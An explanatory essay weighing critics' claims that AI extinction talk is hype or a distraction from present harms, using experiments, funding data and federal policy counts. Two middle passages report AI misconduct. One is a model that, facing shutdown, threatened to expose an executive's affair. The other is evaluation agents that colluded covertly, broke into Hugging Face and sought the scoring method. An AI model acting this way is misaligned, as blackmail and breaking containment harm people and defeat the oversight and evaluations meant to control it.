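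The commercial explanation is weakest for people who do not sell AI. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google, and campaigners such as Nate Soares want a halt that would stop the leading companies from building stronger models. These people may have other interests. Maréchal points to effective altruists' spending on fellowships, think tanks and congressional primaries. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, an essay for the Law and Political Economy Project, notes that the billionaire Peter Thiel once backed the think tank of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author. Such donations give a nonprofit a reason to keep its donors worried, but not to help OpenAI find customers. Maréchal herself describes the effective altruists as feuding with the technology industry's right wing.

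Campaigners could still help sell AI without meaning to. Bender's phrase about "helping those building this stuff sell it" is consistent with this, as is Vinsel's definition, which does not include motives. In that case, though, the sales are an effect of the campaigners' belief and cannot explain why they hold it.

### Whether the power is imaginary

The charge of criti-hype also holds only if the feared power is exaggerated. Merkley's worry about emotion recognition is criti-hype only if the software does not work. If AI systems can do much of what worried people say they can, those people are right to treat them as powerful.

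In 2021 Vinsel expected an "AI Autumn", a cooling of enthusiasm like those before the field's earlier "winters", when interest and funding collapsed. ChatGPT was released in late 2022. In 2023 Hanna and Bender wrote that language models did not understand text, let alone have the ability to reason, and called them "enormous Magic 8 Balls" whose output we interpret as answers.

Their description is out of date. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Two months later, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

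On the May podcast, Hanna and Bender repeated their usual objection to benchmarks. Scores on SWE-bench, a programming test, had risen from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Hanna replied that such tests are weak evidence of real-world performance, and Bender said the answers might have been in the training data. These are sensible doubts about a test score, but they do not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because no training data contained a proof of it and mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company whose system helped find it.

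Bender has also argued that "AI" is not one technology. Bender (2026) writes that separate, purpose-built systems handle protein folding, chess and translation, and that grouping them together creates the illusion of something that learns flexibly. This is true of a chess engine and a protein-folding program, but much less true of the large general-purpose models, which now write software, solve research problems in mathematics and operate other computer programs.

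The argument about extinction depends more on what such models do when they act on their own. On Sanders's panel, Max Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI system learned that it would be shut down, found evidence of an executive's affair in the company's email and threatened to reveal it. Bender replied that Anthropic had been doing "interactive fiction" with its model, Claude, and had got a story back. Her reading was reasonable, since the experimenters had staged the scene. She also described AI agents in general as text generators connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world".

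Two months later, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Random actions would not have got them into Hugging Face, and the break-in was not a fictional scenario.

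The critics' point about responsibility still holds after this episode. Maréchal complained that the panel attributed all the agency to the machine and overlooked the people who build it, deploy it and make money from it. OpenAI's staff chose to run the evaluation and were responsible for containing it. But people can hold them responsible and also believe that the agents were dangerous, as the plaintiffs in the November lawsuit do.

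None of this proves that AI will cause extinction. A system could prove any theorem and still have no goal that conflicts with ours, or no means of acting on one. The agents in July were looking for information about a score, and people found out what they had done. Bender said of superintelligence that "it's never gonna happen". The events of 2026 make that prediction less plausible but do not refute it.

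The critics have a stronger case about money. Scherer argues that the real danger is a financial bubble. The eight most valuable American companies, all heavily invested in AI, account for nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500, and many of the loans behind AI data centres fall due within a few years. If AI transforms the economy, but more slowly than lenders expect, there could still be a crash. This argument does not depend on Scherer's view that language models are "bullshit machines", which is hard to maintain after a year of new proofs.

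Scherer also wrote that AI had produced no measurable gain in economy-wide productivity. He cited a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed programmers by 19% even though they believed they were working faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but national productivity growth is still modest. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. That figure cannot isolate the effect of AI, but it does not yet show the upheaval that the companies have promised.

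Vinsel's original complaint still applies best to forecasts of that upheaval. In late 2025 Sanders released a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. According to Scherer, the senator's staff got the number by giving ChatGPT federal job descriptions and asking it which occupations were most vulnerable.

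## Whether doom talk draws attention from present harms

Vinsel, Hanna and Bender made several charges, including that grand forecasts distract from present harms. *There is a blind spot in AI research*, which Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo published in Nature in October 2016, starts from that charge. The two had helped to organise White House workshops on AI that year. They pointed out that hospitals and courts were already using AI systems, while researchers had no agreed way to measure the lasting effects on people. In one case, a program for predicting pneumonia complications advised doctors to send asthma patients home. The hospital had always put such patients straight into intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further treatment.

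Crawford and Calo believed that thought experiments had drawn attention away from this kind of problem. Superintelligence was the most discussed, but they also blamed the trolley problem, which commentators had adapted to ask whom a driverless car should kill. They wanted funders to pay for studies of how AI systems affect everyone involved.

In a June 2023 editorial, Nature's editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply by Price (2024), quotes their claim that the spectre of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The editors also thought this spectre fed a race between nations and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

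Talk of extinction could distract individuals or institutions from present harms, and either could happen without the other. Reading about extinction might make someone care less about biased algorithms. Governments and foundations might address extinction risk with money, staff and legislative time that they would otherwise have given to present harms.

### What people worry about

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) gives the psychological version of the argument, that bias and misinformation seem trivial next to annihilation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses beforehand. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had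 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with their opening text. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic.

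Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In the second experiment, they asked separately about the likelihood of each harm within ten years and its impact if it happened. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could be chance. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of present harms should have fallen.

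Participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if they were picturing human extinction, and it suggests that a ten-point scale captures such differences poorly.

One result points the other way. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and because testing that many will produce some positive results by chance, they adjusted for this. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the third and largest experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

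The fall was therefore probably noise, although the third experiment was not an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and each person rated every statement about present harms rather than one chosen at random.

The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already lived through the coverage of 2023, so they cannot show what a year of such coverage did. They also cannot settle what happens in institutions, because a participant can rate extinction and discrimination nine out of ten each without trading one off against the other, as a foundation with a fixed budget must.

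In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues made people choose between messages about AI. The researchers take the risk of extinction seriously and wanted to know how to mobilise the public behind regulation. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 15 questions displayed four of the messages, and participants picked the most and least compelling.

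Of the six messages tested, the one about jobs came first and the one about existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came only fourth. A message this weak is unlikely to distract the public from concerns about jobs or children. But inequality also did badly, so the result won't reassure everyone who works on present harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues also note that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions largely decide what happens. Talk of extinction can therefore still distract governments and foundations when the public is indifferent to it. That indifference may even make it easier for a small, well-funded group to influence them.

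### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the institutional argument from the Nature editorial and similar pieces. On their reading, critics say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not yet exist. The critics argue that these effects together distract from the harm AI does today.

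Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this boom, and offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT both excited investors and alarmed people. If one product launch can account for both the boom and the fear, their growing together does not show that the fear contributed to the boom. It may still have contributed, but critics would need evidence of that.

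Executives are also prominent in AI policy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates too, while playing down the dangers of their products. Wealth and power seem to be enough to get executives heard. This is a good reply to the claim that they need talk of doom, though it leaves open whether the warnings of 2023 made policymakers listen to them more.

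The evidence on how companies frame the discussion is thinner. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. That July, the Washington Post reported on a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks. These episodes suggest that companies respond to present harms that embarrass them and may prefer to keep quiet about risks rather than raise alarm, but two examples cannot establish what companies usually do.

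Swoboda and colleagues cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as evidence that talk of existential risk has not distracted politicians from present harms. In 2024 he signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The veto is weaker evidence now that California has adopted SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks, but the state has still legislated on present harms as well.

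Swoboda and colleagues concede that there are some trade-offs. A developer worried about discrimination might spend months removing bias from training data, while one worried about extinction might think that work ineffective. Most of their evidence is anecdotal, and Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, is one of the organisations that critics accuse of causing the distraction. Their broadest evidence comes from a 2023 article by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics, judged partly by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and that ethics organisations were still getting funds. This is evidence against a collapse of attention to present harms, but it does not show how much faster that attention would have grown without talk of extinction.

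### Summits, money and staff

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) reviews 167 papers and sorts the harms they document into 14 categories. It describes a "visibility gap" between these harms and the concerns of governments, and argues that the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process gave priority to speculative catastrophes.

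Many of the papers they reviewed were about bias and discrimination, so by 2023 researchers were studying the problems that Crawford and Calo had found neglected. The summits, however, focused on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this was natural at an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than habitat loss. That is only a partial answer, since companies also sell biased systems across borders. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025, and welcomes the change for the time being.

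AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems, makes the fullest institutional case that doom talk draws attention from present harms. Its 2025 position paper, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, says that work on present and future risks could in theory be complementary, but that longtermist arithmetic prevents this. If a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by a virtually infinite number of future people, no harm to people alive now can outweigh it. A funder who reasons this way will put extinction first however many wrongful arrests there are.

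They support this with examples of money and influence. Citing a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, they say the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship it funded placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the foundation had access, but not that Heinrich neglected present harms as a result.

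Other figures confirm that a lot of money is available for work on extinction risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is sceptical of a central argument for existential risk, reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded $34 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI projects.

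Totals for the other side are harder to find. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026), a blog post for a company that helps people find grants, mentions half a billion dollars from ten foundations for AI ethics, fairness and governance. But the post also counts $40 million from Open Philanthropy, the funder that Müller and Spielkamp associate with the opposite camp. *Views on AI aren't binary – they're plural* (2023) records that some people in AI safety dispute that there is an imbalance at all, which is unsurprising when the categories are this loose.

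Even a proven imbalance in funding would not show that concern about existential risk draws money away from present harms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund exists to reduce global catastrophic risks, so if it stopped funding AI work it would probably spend more on pandemics, not on studies of hiring software. It is more plausible that AI safety draws people away, because a graduate who takes a job in the field cannot also work full-time auditing hiring software. *Views on AI aren't binary* reports a perception that the safety camp has been better at recruiting students.

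### What federal documents cover

Laws and official guidance provide a more direct measure. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. It counted how many mentioned each of 24 risks, and how many of those set out specific steps against it in some detail.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents covering it in detail |
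|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

Fear of extinction does not dominate federal policy. The risk closest to the usual extinction story, an AI system pursuing its own goals, appears in 38 documents, while privacy appears in 184 and discrimination in 87. Dangerous capabilities are mentioned more often than discrimination, but that category includes help with weapons and hacking, which would worry a government even if it had no concern about superintelligence.

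Critics can fairly point to the bottom of the table, where the concentration of power, the first item on Bender's list of worries in 2023, gets detailed treatment in only one document. But federal officials and legislators have paid little attention to rogue AI either, so it is hard to blame the neglect of concentrated power on concern about rogue AI. Hung and colleagues suggest that economic and environmental risks get little coverage because they raise questions of values and distribution that are hard to agree on.

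The counts include proposals that never became law. They leave out state laws, as well as general laws, such as those against discrimination, that apply to AI without mentioning it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify the documents and found that it tended to overstate how much they covered. The totals also combine six years. A better test of distraction would compare the years before and after the open letters of 2023, or check whether present harms got more attention after governments lost interest in extinction risk in 2025.

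### Whether to stop talking about it

Suppose that talk of extinction does draw some attention from present harms. Nature's editors concluded that people should stop talking about it. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, disagrees. He defends a rule from risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

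Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. Price suggests a crude upper limit of one in ten million on the risk from a technology that might kill everyone, which is roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the danger at 5%. Price argues that Nature's editors lacked the expertise and certainty they would have needed to dismiss that danger.

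Müller and Spielkamp object that estimates of the probability of AI destroying a civilisation are only opinions, since nobody can observe how often it happens. Price replies that NASA had no large trials of the shuttle either, and that people often have to rely on rough expert judgement. His argument also avoids their complaint about infinite future generations, because the eight billion people alive today are enough to justify concern about even a very small risk.

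But a foundation that sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously still has to decide how to divide its budget. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and recommends that the same community work on near and distant risks together. Müller and Spielkamp also take long-term risks seriously, and they describe how present harms could lead to catastrophe if human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against threats to human survival. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster caused by AI with the wrong goals, and by Price's rule it would deserve attention even if it were much less likely.
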